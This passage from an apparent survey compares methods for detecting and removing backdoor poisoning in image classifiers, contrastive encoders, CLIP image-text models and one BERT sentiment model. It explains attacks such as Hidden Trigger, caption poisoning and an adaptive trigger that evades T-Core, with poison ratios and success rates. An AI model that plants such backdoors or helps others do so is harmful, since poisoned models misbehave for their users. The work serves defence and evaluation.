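On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment was easier to detect than the other attack, although it is meant to be the stronger of the two. An attack that compresses the features of triggered images also makes those images unusually alike, which may give these detectors a clearer signal. On ImageNet-100, DeDe performed close to chance on both attacks. The size and variety of the dataset seem to matter more here than the choice of attack.

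The precision figures overstate how precise the detectors would be when cleaning a dataset. Random guessing has a precision equal to the share of poisoned images in the test, so its precision of nearly 50% suggests that about half of the test images were poisoned. DeDe's CIFAR-10 result for Noisy Alignment would then imply a false positive rate of about 17%. In a training set with 5% poison, fewer than one in five of the images DeDe flagged would be poisoned.

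The same test helps to interpret Beatrix's poor result in 2023, when it caught 2.8% of the coloured-square images. Chen, Gui and colleagues gave supervised detectors a clean subset equal to 5% of the data, and Beatrix caught 66% of the images from essentially the same attack. The backdoor was also far more effective in their experiments. Either difference could have improved detection, and neither paper separates their effects.

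Chen, Gui and colleagues did not test ASSET, so its 95% average does not directly show how well it detects Noisy Alignment. Two photographs joined side by side look unlike an ordinary CIFAR-10 or ImageNet image, so ASSET might easily separate them from its trusted set. But images collected from the web include many harmless collages, which ASSET could confuse with poison.

### Removing the backdoor without finding the poison

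Some defences skip detection. Saha and colleagues use distillation, training a new encoder (the student) to reproduce how the poisoned encoder arranges a set of clean unlabelled images. The student never sees the trigger during distillation, so it should not learn how the poisoned encoder responds to it.

Distillation was tested on MoCo v2 encoders trained on ImageNet-100 with 1% poison. When it used clean images equal to a quarter of the dataset, the average number of triggered images assigned to the target fell from 1,683 to 38, and clean accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5% of the dataset, the number fell to 54 and accuracy to 32.1%. A quarter of ImageNet-100 is about 32,000 trusted images, compared with the 1,000 that ASSET used. Distillation also reduced the success rate of Noisy Alignment to below 1%, again with a considerable loss of accuracy.

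A developer can also remove the conditions that an attack exploits. Noisy Alignment depends on random crops placing the two halves of a poisoned image in separate views. Chen, Gui and colleagues prevented this by requiring every crop to cover at least 80% of the image, and the attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. However, accuracy on clean images also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%, because contrastive learning relies on varied crops to learn useful features.

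Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, extend the threat to models that learn embeddings and cluster images at the same time, without using labels. A trigger that survives in both views first shapes the embeddings, and a second loss, which pushes both views into the same cluster, then strengthens the link. Clean images still cluster much as before, while triggered ones end up in the wrong groups. Zhou and colleagues propose distillation on a small clean set, which restores much of the model's ability to cluster triggered images but leaves some of the trigger's influence.

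## Detecting poison in data used to fine-tune a pretrained model

Fine-tuning data comes with labels, so detectors that search one class at a time can work as intended. But the model already has useful features before it sees any poison. Fine-tuning changes these features little or not at all, so the poisoned samples may never form a distinct group among the embeddings.

### What a trigger can change

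Training from scratch builds a strong feature for the trigger because the trigger predicts the target label so well. A pretrained network already has features for fur, wheels and wings that predict most of the labels, so fine-tuning is less likely to build a new one for the trigger.

In last-layer fine-tuning, training can't build any new features. Let h be the embedding of a clean image, and suppose that adding the trigger changes it to h + d. The last layer computes a logit for each class c from a weight vector w_c, so the trigger raises the lead of the target class t over class c by

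(w_t − w_c) · d.

If the pretrained model is frozen and only a linear classifier is trained on its features, training can change the classifier's weights but not d, the shift in the features that the trigger causes. Suppose the score for "dog" is 6 higher than the score for "bird" on a picture of a dog. If d has length 0.5, the "bird" weight vector's component along d must exceed the "dog" vector's by more than 12 for the trigger to work. If d has length 3, a difference of more than 2 is enough. If d is zero, no choice of weights produces a backdoor. Full fine-tuning can also make d longer.

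A small shift also makes detection harder. Training from scratch tends to move poisoned images from different classes into one group, because they share a trigger and a label. In a frozen embedding, if d is small, a dog image with the trigger and the label "bird" stays near the other dogs, and a truck image with the same trigger and label stays near the other trucks. The "bird" class then contains several scattered groups of poisoned images, so k-means with two clusters and a search along a single direction are both poorly suited to finding them.

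Pan and colleagues plotted two-dimensional projections of the embeddings for BadNets and Blended, and found that clean and poisoned images overlapped more after transfer learning than after training from scratch. Similar plots in *Secure Transfer Learning* show a clear boundary when the whole network is fine-tuned, and a blurred boundary or none when only the final layers are fine-tuned. The results agree when the earlier layers are frozen, but differ when the whole network is fine-tuned. The amount of data may explain the difference. *Secure Transfer Learning* fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10, while Pan and colleagues used about a tenth as many images, which would leave the pretrained features less changed.

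### The Hidden Trigger attack

Hidden Trigger, a clean-label attack from 2019, exploits the fact that embeddings stay fixed in last-layer fine-tuning. The attacker takes an image of the target class and adjusts its pixels slightly until the pretrained model gives it nearly the same embedding as a triggered image from another class. If g is the pretrained encoder and s the triggered image, he looks for an image z that minimises

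‖g(z) − g(s)‖²

while keeping every pixel of z close to the original. The trigger itself never appears in the training data. When the last layer learns to assign z to the target class, it also learns to assign triggered images with similar embeddings to that class.

The attacker has to know the pretrained model or one with similar features. *Secure Transfer Learning* assumes that an attacker who poisons only the fine-tuning data knows neither the encoder's architecture nor its weights. This seems optimistic when the developer uses a popular public model, because an attacker could guess which one.

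### Eight detectors on two small datasets

In 2023, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models that others had pretrained on ImageNet. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a small vision transformer for STL-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs. They tested full fine-tuning with BadNets at a poison ratio of 20% and Sleeper Agent at 5%, and last-layer fine-tuning with Blended at 20% and Hidden Trigger at 5%. They used different attacks in the two settings because some attacks, such as Blended in full fine-tuning, did not achieve a high success rate.

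The table gives the share of poisoned images each detector caught, first on CIFAR-10 and then on STL-10.

| Detector | BadNets, full | Sleeper Agent, full | Blended, last layer | Hidden Trigger, last layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 82.3% / 54.4% | 39.2% / 11.2% | 11.6% / 16.6% | 53.6% / 25.6% | 46.7% / 27.0% |
| SPECTRE | 85.1% / 76.8% | 53.6% / 17.2% | 68.5% / 16.0% | 74.4% / 46.4% | 70.4% / 39.1% |
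| Beatrix | 64.4% / 86.9% | 66.8% / 74.8% | 13.1% / 56.7% | 89.6% / 89.2% | 58.5% / 76.9% |
| Activation Clustering | 21.6% / 34.6% | 57.2% / 18.0% | 0.6% / 9.8% | 41.6% / 8.4% | 30.3% / 17.7% |
| ABL | 59.8% / 81.2% | 48.4% / 57.2% | 49.3% / 75.3% | 61.2% / 75.6% | 54.7% / 72.3% |
| STRIP | 92.3% / 83.2% | 25.6% / 0% | 67.1% / 52.9% | 35.6% / 71.2% | 55.2% / 51.8% |
| Confusion training | 94.6% / 98.3% | 78.0% / 82.4% | 0% / 98.7% | 82.4% / 96.4% | 63.8% / 94.0% |
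| ASSET | 98.7% / 97.7% | 95.2% / 90.8% | 99.2% / 99.6% | 95.6% / 99.2% | 97.2% / 96.8% |

ASSET caught at least 90.8% of the poison and wrongly flagged at most 1.03% of the clean images. After its deletions, the attack success rate was at most 16.2%, compared with 56.4% to 99.6% without a defence. It also had 1,000 trusted images, which is a lot relative to fine-tuning sets of a few thousand.

Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and ABL again flagged 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, which at a poison ratio of 20% is 30% of the dataset. Flagging that many images at random would therefore have caught 30% of the poison. Spectral Signatures caught less than that on Blended in both datasets, and SPECTRE did so on STL-10.

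Pan and colleagues note that the earlier detectors' results on CIFAR-10 look more consistent in full fine-tuning than in last-layer fine-tuning, perhaps because full fine-tuning is closer to training from scratch. The seven earlier detectors averaged 62.1% in full fine-tuning and 46.3% in last-layer fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but the averages on STL-10 were almost the same, at 55.4% and 52.8%. Because each setting used different attacks, even the CIFAR-10 gap is weak evidence about fine-tuning itself. The gap comes entirely from the Blended attack, and the same detectors caught more of the Hidden Trigger images in last-layer fine-tuning (62.6%) than of the Sleeper Agent images in full fine-tuning (52.7%).

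### Comparing equal poison ratios

Comparing these rates with the main results for training from scratch would be misleading, because those results used BadNets and Blended at 5% poisoning, not 20%. At 20%, poisoned images make up about two-thirds of the target class, which could hurt some detectors whether or not the model is pretrained. The same 2023 study also tested both attacks at 20% on CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch, which allows a fairer comparison.

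| Detector | BadNets, from scratch | BadNets, full fine-tuning | Blended, from scratch | Blended, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 91.8% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 11.6% |
| SPECTRE | 98.3% | 85.1% | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| Beatrix | 98.9% | 64.4% | 99.7% | 13.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 89.1% | 21.6% | 96.9% | 0.6% |
| ABL | 54.1% | 59.8% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| STRIP | 96.7% | 92.3% | 83.3% | 67.1% |
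| Confusion training | 99.8% | 94.6% | 63.4% | 0% |
| ASSET | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

All four detectors that search embeddings caught less of the poison after fine-tuning than after training from scratch, and each fell by more than 30 percentage points on Blended, where the features were frozen. Results for ABL, which uses only the loss, hardly changed. This pattern supports the explanation that pretraining hides the poison among the features. But the datasets also differed in size, and the tests with training from scratch had ten times as many poisoned images. SPECTRE in particular must estimate a covariance matrix from each class, which is harder with fewer samples.

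Confusion training also fell on Blended, from 63.4% to 0%, because it flagged no images, clean or poisoned, in the last-layer test on CIFAR-10. It deletes images only from classes that appear to contain two groups, and it may have found no such class. It caught nearly all the poison from the same attack on STL-10, so frozen features alone don't explain the failure.

### How large ASSET's lead was

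*ASSET* reports in its abstract that its detector's average detection rate in transfer learning is 33.2% higher than that of the best existing method, but the paper's results don't support this figure. On CIFAR-10, ASSET beat SPECTRE, the earlier method with the highest average, by 26.8 percentage points. It beat confusion training by 33.4 points, so the abstract's figure may come from a comparison with the wrong method.

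On STL-10, ASSET beat the best earlier method, confusion training, by only 2.8 points. Over all eight tests, ASSET averaged 97.0% and confusion training 78.9%. Most of that gap comes from one test in which confusion training flagged nothing.

In full fine-tuning on STL-10, confusion training caught more of the BadNets images than ASSET did, and attack success rates after retraining were slightly lower for both attacks (7.7% and 11.2%, compared with 8.9% and 15.4% for ASSET). But in the BadNets test it also deleted 10.5% of the clean images, compared with 0.5% for ASSET, which is a more serious loss for a developer with only a few thousand images.

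### Thirteen images that kept a backdoor working

In the Blended test on STL-10, confusion training caught 98.7% of the poisoned images, yet the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time after retraining. Pan and colleagues report taking 1,000 trusted images from the dataset's test set and using half of the rest for fine-tuning. STL-10 has 8,000 test images, so the fine-tuning set would have contained 3,500 images, 700 of them poisoned, and confusion training would have missed 9 of those.

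The reported detection rates don't fit this split. At a poison ratio of 5%, all of them are multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 poisoned images in a set of 5,000 but not 175 in a set of 3,500. The numbers of images that Spectral Signatures flagged also imply a set of 5,000. If the set was that size, 1,000 images were poisoned in the Blended test and confusion training missed 13 of them.

The next table compares this result with others, assuming 5,000 images in every case.

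| Dataset | Attack | Detector | Poisoned images missed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Blended | ASSET | 4 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | ASSET | 8 | 16.2% |
| STL-10 | Hidden Trigger | Confusion training | 9 | 1.3% |
| STL-10 | Blended | Confusion training | 13 | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | ASSET | 13 | 10.2% |
| STL-10 | BadNets | Confusion training | 17 | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Confusion training | 54 | 93.2% |

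On STL-10, confusion training missed nine more Blended-poisoned images than ASSET did, which seems to have raised the attack's success rate from 1.4% to 90.2%. The clean images that each detector deleted may have contributed. Confusion training wrongly flagged 6.6% of the clean images, or about 263. If these all came from the target class, which had about 500 clean images, only about 237 remained alongside the 13 poisoned ones, and about 5% of the class was still poisoned. ASSET flagged about 7 clean images, so less than 1% of the class was still poisoned. The 90.2% could also be an error in the paper. Either way, the study's limit of 30 missed poisoned images, which it used for training from scratch, is too high for a fine-tuning set this small.

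### One test on text

Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They poisoned 10% of the sentences, using the meaningless string "cf mn bb tq" as the trigger.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 79.8% | 18.1% | 68.4% | 90.3% |
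| ASSET | 100% | 3.77% | 10.3% | 91.6% |

The attack's remaining success rate of 10.3% is close to the model's ordinary error rate of 8.4%, so ASSET probably removed the backdoor entirely. About a quarter of the sentences it flagged were clean. The paper suggests that Activation Clustering did poorly because BERT relies on pretrained features. But the method caught far more of the poison here than in any of the eight image tests, perhaps because the poison was a minority of its class. With two classes of equal size, poisoning 10% of the data leaves about a sixth of the target class poisoned, the kind of small cluster the method is designed to find.

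The test involved one dataset, one conspicuous trigger and one earlier detector, so it is weak evidence about text in general.

### When the detector can train only the final layers

In 2025, *Secure Transfer Learning* repeated the comparison for developers whose hardware can't train a whole network. The test used an encoder pretrained with SimCLR on unlabelled STL-10 images, followed by a classifier of three linear layers, called the head. Only the head was trained on the suspect data, the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The attacker poisoned 20% of the target class (1,250 images, or 2.5% of the dataset). Each cell below gives the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the attack success rate after retraining.

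| Detector | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | ASR 92.2% | ASR 89.1% |
| STRIP | 6.1% / 6.2% / 87.2% | 6.0% / 5.2% / 83.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 71.9% / 5.6% / 76.0% | 0% / 6.9% / 82.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 49.8% / 37.2% / 59.2% | 64.5% / 36.8% / 39.2% |
| SPECTRE | 22.2% / 37.9% / 74.8% | 29.4% / 37.7% / 68.6% |
| Confusion training | 0% / not given / 92.2% | 0% / not given / 89.1% |
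| ASSET | 32.2% / 1.2% / 64.7% | 22.9% / 1.5% / 87.1% |

No detector stopped either attack. ASSET detected only 286 of the 1,250 Blended images (23%), although it had detected 99.2% of Blended images in its developers' last-layer test on the same dataset. It was given 1,000 trusted images in both tests. SPECTRE flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones.

The lower poison ratio and the different encoder may account for some of the drop, but how much of its own network ASSET could train probably matters more. In the 2023 tests, the developer trained only the last layer, but ASSET could train a separate full network to find the poison. The 2025 paper adapted the detectors to fit its limit on computation, and it attributes the failure of ASSET and confusion training to the small number of weights left to optimise. If this is right, the two results are compatible, and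 ASSET can detect poison in fine-tuning data only if the defender has enough computing power to train a full network.

Confusion training normally gives poisoned images the lowest losses. When training was limited to the head, many clean images remained among the 40% of images with the lowest losses, so the defender could not tell which of these to delete.

ABL's assumption that a model learns poisoned images faster than clean ones also failed. The head learned clean and BadNets images at a similar pace, and it learned clean images faster than Blended ones. On German traffic signs, ABL selected the 1,960 images (5%) with the lowest losses, and none of them was poisoned in either attack. When the encoder already contained a backdoor with the same trigger, the same selection included 401 or 458 poisoned images, depending on how the attacker had tampered with the encoder. The head learned the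 poison quickly in those cases because the encoder already responded to the trigger. Gao and colleagues' Telltale detector doesn't depend on which loss is lower, so these results don't rule it out.

### An encoder that may itself contain a backdoor

Cleaning the fine-tuning data offers no protection if the pretrained model is already backdoored. An attacker can publish his own backdoored encoder, tamper with a clean one and upload it again, or poison the data someone else uses to train one. *Secure Transfer Learning* considers a developer who downloads both the encoder and the labelled images and doesn't know whether either is safe. Two independent attackers may have used different triggers, or a single dishonest supplier may have put the same trigger in both. If the trigger is the same, cleaning only the data or only the encoder may leave the backdoor working.

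The paper's defence, Trusted Core Bootstrapping (T-Core), starts without a trusted encoder or any images known to be clean. It builds up from a few images that it identifies as very likely to be clean, instead of looking for poison. It assumes that, in each class, clean images outnumber poisoned ones and the most typical clean images keep the same neighbours as they pass through the network's layers.

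T-Core works as follows:

1. Train a head on the suspect data without changing the encoder. Record each image's activations at the encoder's output and at the first two layers of the head.
2. In each class, run DBSCAN on the activations from each of the three layers. Keep only images that belong to the largest cluster in all three.
3. For each remaining image, find its 50 nearest neighbours at each layer and count those that appear in all three lists and have the same label. Select the images with the highest counts as seeds, up to 1% of the class.
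4. Run confusion training on the head, with the seeds as the base set. Add the 5% of the other images with the highest losses to the trusted set, and repeat until it reaches a tenth of the dataset. (The paper also gives a fifth as the default.)
5. Raise the loss on the whole dataset by changing only the encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale its features, until training accuracy falls below 20%. Then restore accuracy on the trusted images by learning a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, by which the channel's weights are multiplied. Distrust the 10% of channels with the lowest numbers in each layer.
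6. Reset the distrusted channels to random weights and train them, together with a new head, on the trusted images. Gradually add more images that this model finds easy, and stop when it has used 90% of the dataset.

Steps 4 and 6 use the loss in opposite ways. In step 4, confusion training makes the head forget the real classes, so the images with the highest losses are clean, even when the low-loss images are a mix of clean and poisoned ones. In step 6, the model has learned the real classes from trusted images alone, so an image with a low loss probably has the right label.

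A low loss becomes less reliable towards the end, when the images left over are either poisoned or unusual. T-Core then trains a temporary copy of the model on the leftover images for one epoch and adds the 5% whose loss falls least. This assumes that a model learns a trigger faster than a difficult clean image. The same assumption failed for ABL, but here it affects only the last additions.

### How well the trusted set holds up

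The seeds contained no poisoned images in 212 of 225 tests, which covered five datasets with 10% to 30% of the target class poisoned. Most of the exceptions came from a dataset of house-number photographs in which neighbouring digits are often visible. When the trusted set had grown to a tenth of the dataset, it contained no more than 7 poisoned images in any of 35 tests.

The trusted set can't grow much further by the same method. The paper states that less than 1% of the trusted images are poisoned when the set reaches half the dataset, but by its own counts, 82 of the 2,500 trusted images on STL-10 (3.3%) carried the BadNets trigger.

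The results of T-Core's last stage depend on how much of the data it includes before stopping. With the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, the first 90% of the data included 13 of the 1,250 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against a model trained on it. At 95%, the data included 88 poisoned images and the success rate was 79.4%. Stopping at 90% would give T-Core a true positive rate of 99.0%, but it would also discard about 3,760 clean images, a false positive rate of 7.7%. At that limit, T-Core discards a tenth of the data even when none of it is poisoned.

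The next table shows some results with a backdoored encoder and clean fine-tuning data. BadEncoder and DRUPE modify an already trained encoder, while CTRL and the patch attack of Saha and colleagues poison the encoder's pretraining data.

| Encoder attack | Fine-tuning data | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | traffic signs | 99.6% | 3.9% | 80.8% | 90.9% |
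| BadEncoder | STL-10 | 98.5% | 4.3% | 76.6% | 55.2% |
| DRUPE | house numbers | 96.3% | 5.6% | 58.4% | 87.4% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 44.9% | 3.1% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Patch | ten ImageNet classes | 36.5% | 0.4% | 82.9% | 72.4% |

In all 17 tests of this kind, the attack success rate after T-Core was at most 6.5%. The paper also reports rates below 10% when only the data was poisoned and when the same trigger was in both the data and the encoder.

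The effect on accuracy is less encouraging. *Secure Transfer Learning* reports that accuracy improves in most cases, with STL-10 (5,000 training images) as the exception. In the 17 tests, accuracy rose in all nine that used traffic signs or house numbers, but fell in all eight that used photographs of objects, including those on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images. The gains are not due only to the defence, because T-Core retrained up to a tenth of the encoder as well as the head, while the undefended model trained only the head.

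T-Core needs little time and memory because it retrains only a small part of the encoder. On CIFAR-10, it took about 18 minutes and at most 5.3 gigabytes of graphics memory.

An attacker who knows how T-Core selects its seeds can still defeat it. The paper's test used a faint trigger, optimised to bring the activations of triggered images close to the average of the target-class seeds in several layers at once. When the trigger could change each pixel by up to 4 out of 255 brightness levels, no poisoned image became a seed and the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time after the defence. At 12 levels, 4 poisoned images became seeds and the attack succeeded 21.5% of the time. At 16 levels, 38 became seeds and it succeeded 92.5% of the time. The paper describes 16 levels as a significant perturbation, but Pan and colleagues allowed the same amount in their tests of ordinary clean-label attacks.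 The attacker in this test also had the encoder and the whole fine-tuning set, which a dishonest supplier of both would have but an ordinary contributor of images would not.

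## Detecting poison in web-scale image-text and language data

Most of the tests described so far used no more than about 130,000 images, each from one of a fixed set of classes. Image-text and language models train on millions of unsorted samples, with captions or running text in place of class labels. Attacks on these models can also succeed with a much smaller share of poisoned samples, often 0.01% or less.

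Each of these changes makes detection harder. As with unlabelled images, a detector has to search the whole dataset as one group. By the earlier calculation for Spectral Signatures, a poison ratio of 0.01% adds a variance of 0.0001D² to that group, about 1/800 of what 500 poisoned images add to one class of CIFAR-10. False positives also matter more. At that ratio, if a detector flagged every poisoned sample and 1% of the clean ones, 99% of the flagged samples would be clean.

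### Captions in place of labels

CLIP, the standard method for training image-text models, extends contrastive learning from two views of one image to an image and its caption. An image encoder and a text encoder map both into the same embedding space. CLIP uses the InfoNCE loss described earlier, so an image's loss is low when it is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second term compares each caption with the images in the batch in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two.

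Suppose the temperature τ is 0.1 and a batch has three captions. A dog picture with a similarity of 0.5 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other two has a loss of 0.04. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch to a dog picture and gives it the caption "a photo of a banana". If the patched picture has a similarity of 0.1 to that caption, 0.5 to another picture's dog caption and 0.1 to the third, its loss is 4.0. The image encoder can lower this loss by learning to associate the patch with "banana".

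A trained CLIP model can work as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labelled images. It compares a picture with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the most similar caption.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that contrastive image-text models can be attacked with very little poison. They added a patch to 300 images (0.01%) in Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web, and gave those images captions about the target. The attack succeeded about 50% of the time. Making the model misclassify one particular picture took even less poison. Three copies of that picture with false captions succeeded 40% of the time, with 1,000 possible classes. This second attack is not a backdoor because it has no trigger.

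Poisoning captions is harder than poisoning labels in one respect, because training can reduce the loss on a false pair by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's. Only moving the image's embedding makes the image encoder respond to the patch. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions containing the target word, since moving the embeddings of the patched images is easier than moving those of all the captions. In the resulting models, two images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images.

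### Why poisoned pairs have few close neighbours

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* presents the first detector tested widely on such data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) argue that the trigger is such a strong signal that CLIP places poisoned images in a separate region, far from all the clean ones. That region would be crowded if an attacker had poisoned a large share of the data, but at a poison ratio of 0.01%, a random batch of 2,048 pairs contains on average only 0.2 poisoned ones. A poisoned image in such a batch therefore usually has no similar image near it, and its closest neighbours are distant clean images.

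The detector works as follows:

1. Train CLIP on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
2. Draw a random batch and compute the embeddings of its images and captions.
3. For each image, find the k nearest embeddings in the batch, with k = 16 by default, and compute a score that is high if the image's neighbourhood is sparse.
4. Repeat until every image has a score, delete the images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

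This method uses no class labels, trusted images or estimate of the poison ratio, but the defender still has to decide how much data to delete. Comparing images within small batches also takes much less computation than comparing millions of images with one another.

Huang and colleagues tried several scores. The simplest, k-dist, is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) divides this distance by the same distance for each neighbour and averages the results:

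SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of the image q. A score near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours' surroundings.

In an example with one-dimensional embeddings and k = 2, five clean images lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a poisoned one lies at 10. Five more clean images, of a rarer and more varied kind, lie at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140.

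| Image | Two nearest neighbours | k-dist | k-dist of the neighbours | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean, at 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| clean, at 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| poisoned, at 10 | 4 and 3 | 7 | 2 and 1 | 5.25 |
| clean, at 120 | 110 and 130 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 1 |

The clean image at 120 looks more suspicious than the poisoned one when judged by k-dist alone. SLOF corrects this because the images around 120 are just as far from their neighbors as the image at 120 is from its own.

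The score can miss poisoned images once a batch contains more than k of them, because their nearest neighbours can then all be poisoned too. If the attacker in the example adds two more poisoned images, at 10.1 and 10.2, the one at 10.1 has a k-dist of 0.1 and its neighbours each have 0.2, so its SLOF is only 0.5.

A third score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio in the SLOF formula to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data locally occupies. Doubling a circle's radius quadruples its area, for example, so the same ratio of distances means a larger difference in density in a plane than along a line.

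### Testing the scores on Conceptual Captions

Many links in Conceptual Captions no longer work, so Huang and colleagues trained on 2.3 million pairs. The images are real web data, but the researchers planted the poison. Their patch attack succeeded 100% of the time at a poison ratio of 0.01%, about 230 pairs, while Carlini and Terzis reported a success rate of roughly 50%. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues wrote the poisoned captions in the same standard form that the zero-shot classifier uses, while Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the dataset.

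The table compares the scores with ABL, with the detection stage of SafeCLIP (a training method designed to resist poison) and with Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. It gives each detector's false positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the poison. The encoder is a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Poison ratio | ABL | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP | SLOF |
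|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 99.5% | 13.7% | 52.6% | 0.25% |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 87.1% | 95.6% | 98.0% | 11.2% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 89.8% | 1.9% | 46.5% | 0.30% |
| Blended | 0.1% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.03% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 93.1% | 25.9% | 51.8% | 4.4% |

ABL was close to useless, as it had been on unlabelled images with patches. Cognitive Distillation did well on most triggers, but Huang and colleagues had adjusted it using knowledge a real defender would not have. In supervised training, a model can produce its output from a smaller part of a poisoned image than of a clean one. They found that the opposite holds for CLIP and reversed the detection rule to match.

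The clean-label attack was the hardest to detect. It adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention a banana, so the poisoned images have varied, truthful captions, which probably keeps them closer to ordinary pictures of bananas.

Huang and colleagues' main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one. SLOF's AUC on the clean-label attack is 97.1%, but at the 11.2% false positive rate in the table, it would flag about 258,000 clean pairs to catch about 1,530 poisoned ones. A high AUC shows that a score ranks samples well, but it doesn't guarantee that a defender can find a good threshold. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) gives an extreme example from a related problem, detecting poison in documents that a language model looks up when it answers a question. When the attacker padded the poisoned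 documents to normal length, one detector's AUC held at 95.3%, but the share of poison it missed at its chosen threshold rose from 0% to 98.6%.

Deleting a fixed share of the data avoids the need for a precise threshold. When Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained, the success rate fell below 1% for every attack except the one using an image filter (9.6%) and the one with several targets (15.0%). Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most one percentage point. But accuracy was only about 17% before the deletions, because 2.3 million pairs is a small training set for CLIP, so we can't tell from this test how much accuracy a stronger model would lose. Many of the deleted pairs were useless anyway, such as placeholder pictures stating that an image is no longer available.

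The scores held up at higher poison ratios too, as the next table shows for the patch attack. The scores in it are AUCs.

| Poison ratio | Poisoned images per batch | k | k-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 16 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 95.4% | 63.0% |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 100% | 100% |

SLOF's performance collapses at 10% poisoning but recovers when k exceeds the number of poisoned images in a batch, which fits the explanation that poisoned images otherwise hide one another. The results at 1% and 5% don't fit it, because those batches also contain more than 16 poisoned images. Poisoned images may therefore be more spread out than clean ones, as Huang and colleagues also suggest. Low poisoning ratios matter most for web data. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web dataset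 by buying expired domains costs $10, while poisoning 0.1% costs $10,000.

Detection was less reliable with a vision transformer as the image encoder. At a threshold that caught 95% of the poison, SLOF also flagged 22.9% of clean pairs for the patch attack and 62.7% for Blended, though k-dist flagged only 6.2% and 0.07%. Huang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training whatever model the developer wants. On a larger dataset of 12 million pairs, SLOF's AUC stayed at 99.5% or higher for most attacks but fell from 97.1% to 89.7% for the clean-label attack.

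Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics cards, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. The claim that one can clean Conceptual Captions in a quarter of an hour is based on this figure, which excludes the time to train the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings. That training takes about 100 GPU hours, a hundred times as much computation as the scoring, and the developer must then train again on the cleaned data.

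### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison and looked through the highest-scoring images. They found near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These pictures occur 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset, which is a larger share than a deliberate attack needs.

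To check whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, they adapted Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger from a trained model. The pattern they recovered from their own model made it match 92.4% of ImageNet test images with the cake caption. A pattern recovered from a public OpenCLIP model trained on the 12-million-pair dataset made that model do the same for 98.9% of the images.

A search of this kind might find a strong pattern for any caption. When Huang and colleagues repeated it for "a photo of great white shark", the two patterns they found worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shark searches started from random pixels while the cake search started from a picture of the cake. Matching an image that contains cake-like features with a caption about a cake is also not clearly an error. The repeated images certainly exist, but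 the evidence that they act as a backdoor is weaker.

### Filtering before any training

Training CLIP on the suspect data takes more compute than any other part of Huang and colleagues' method. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by computing embeddings with public CLIP encoders that have never seen the data. These encoders have not learned the trigger, so TraceGuard looks for relationships that an attack needs in order to influence training.

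One of TraceGuard's six features finds the ten images most similar to the one in each image-text pair and measures how similar their captions are to the pair's own caption. A dog picture with a caption about bananas gets a low value because most of its neighbours have captions about dogs. Another feature measures how often a phrase from the caption recurs in the dataset, because an attacker has to repeat the target. A third removes each phrase in turn and tests whether the caption then fits its neighbours better.

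A clean pair can have an unusual value for any one of these features, so TraceGuard combines them into five rankings and counts how many place each pair in their top 10%. It looks for a point in one of the rankings where this count drops, and uses shared phrases or gaps in the feature values to adjust the selection. The defender doesn't need to know the poison ratio.

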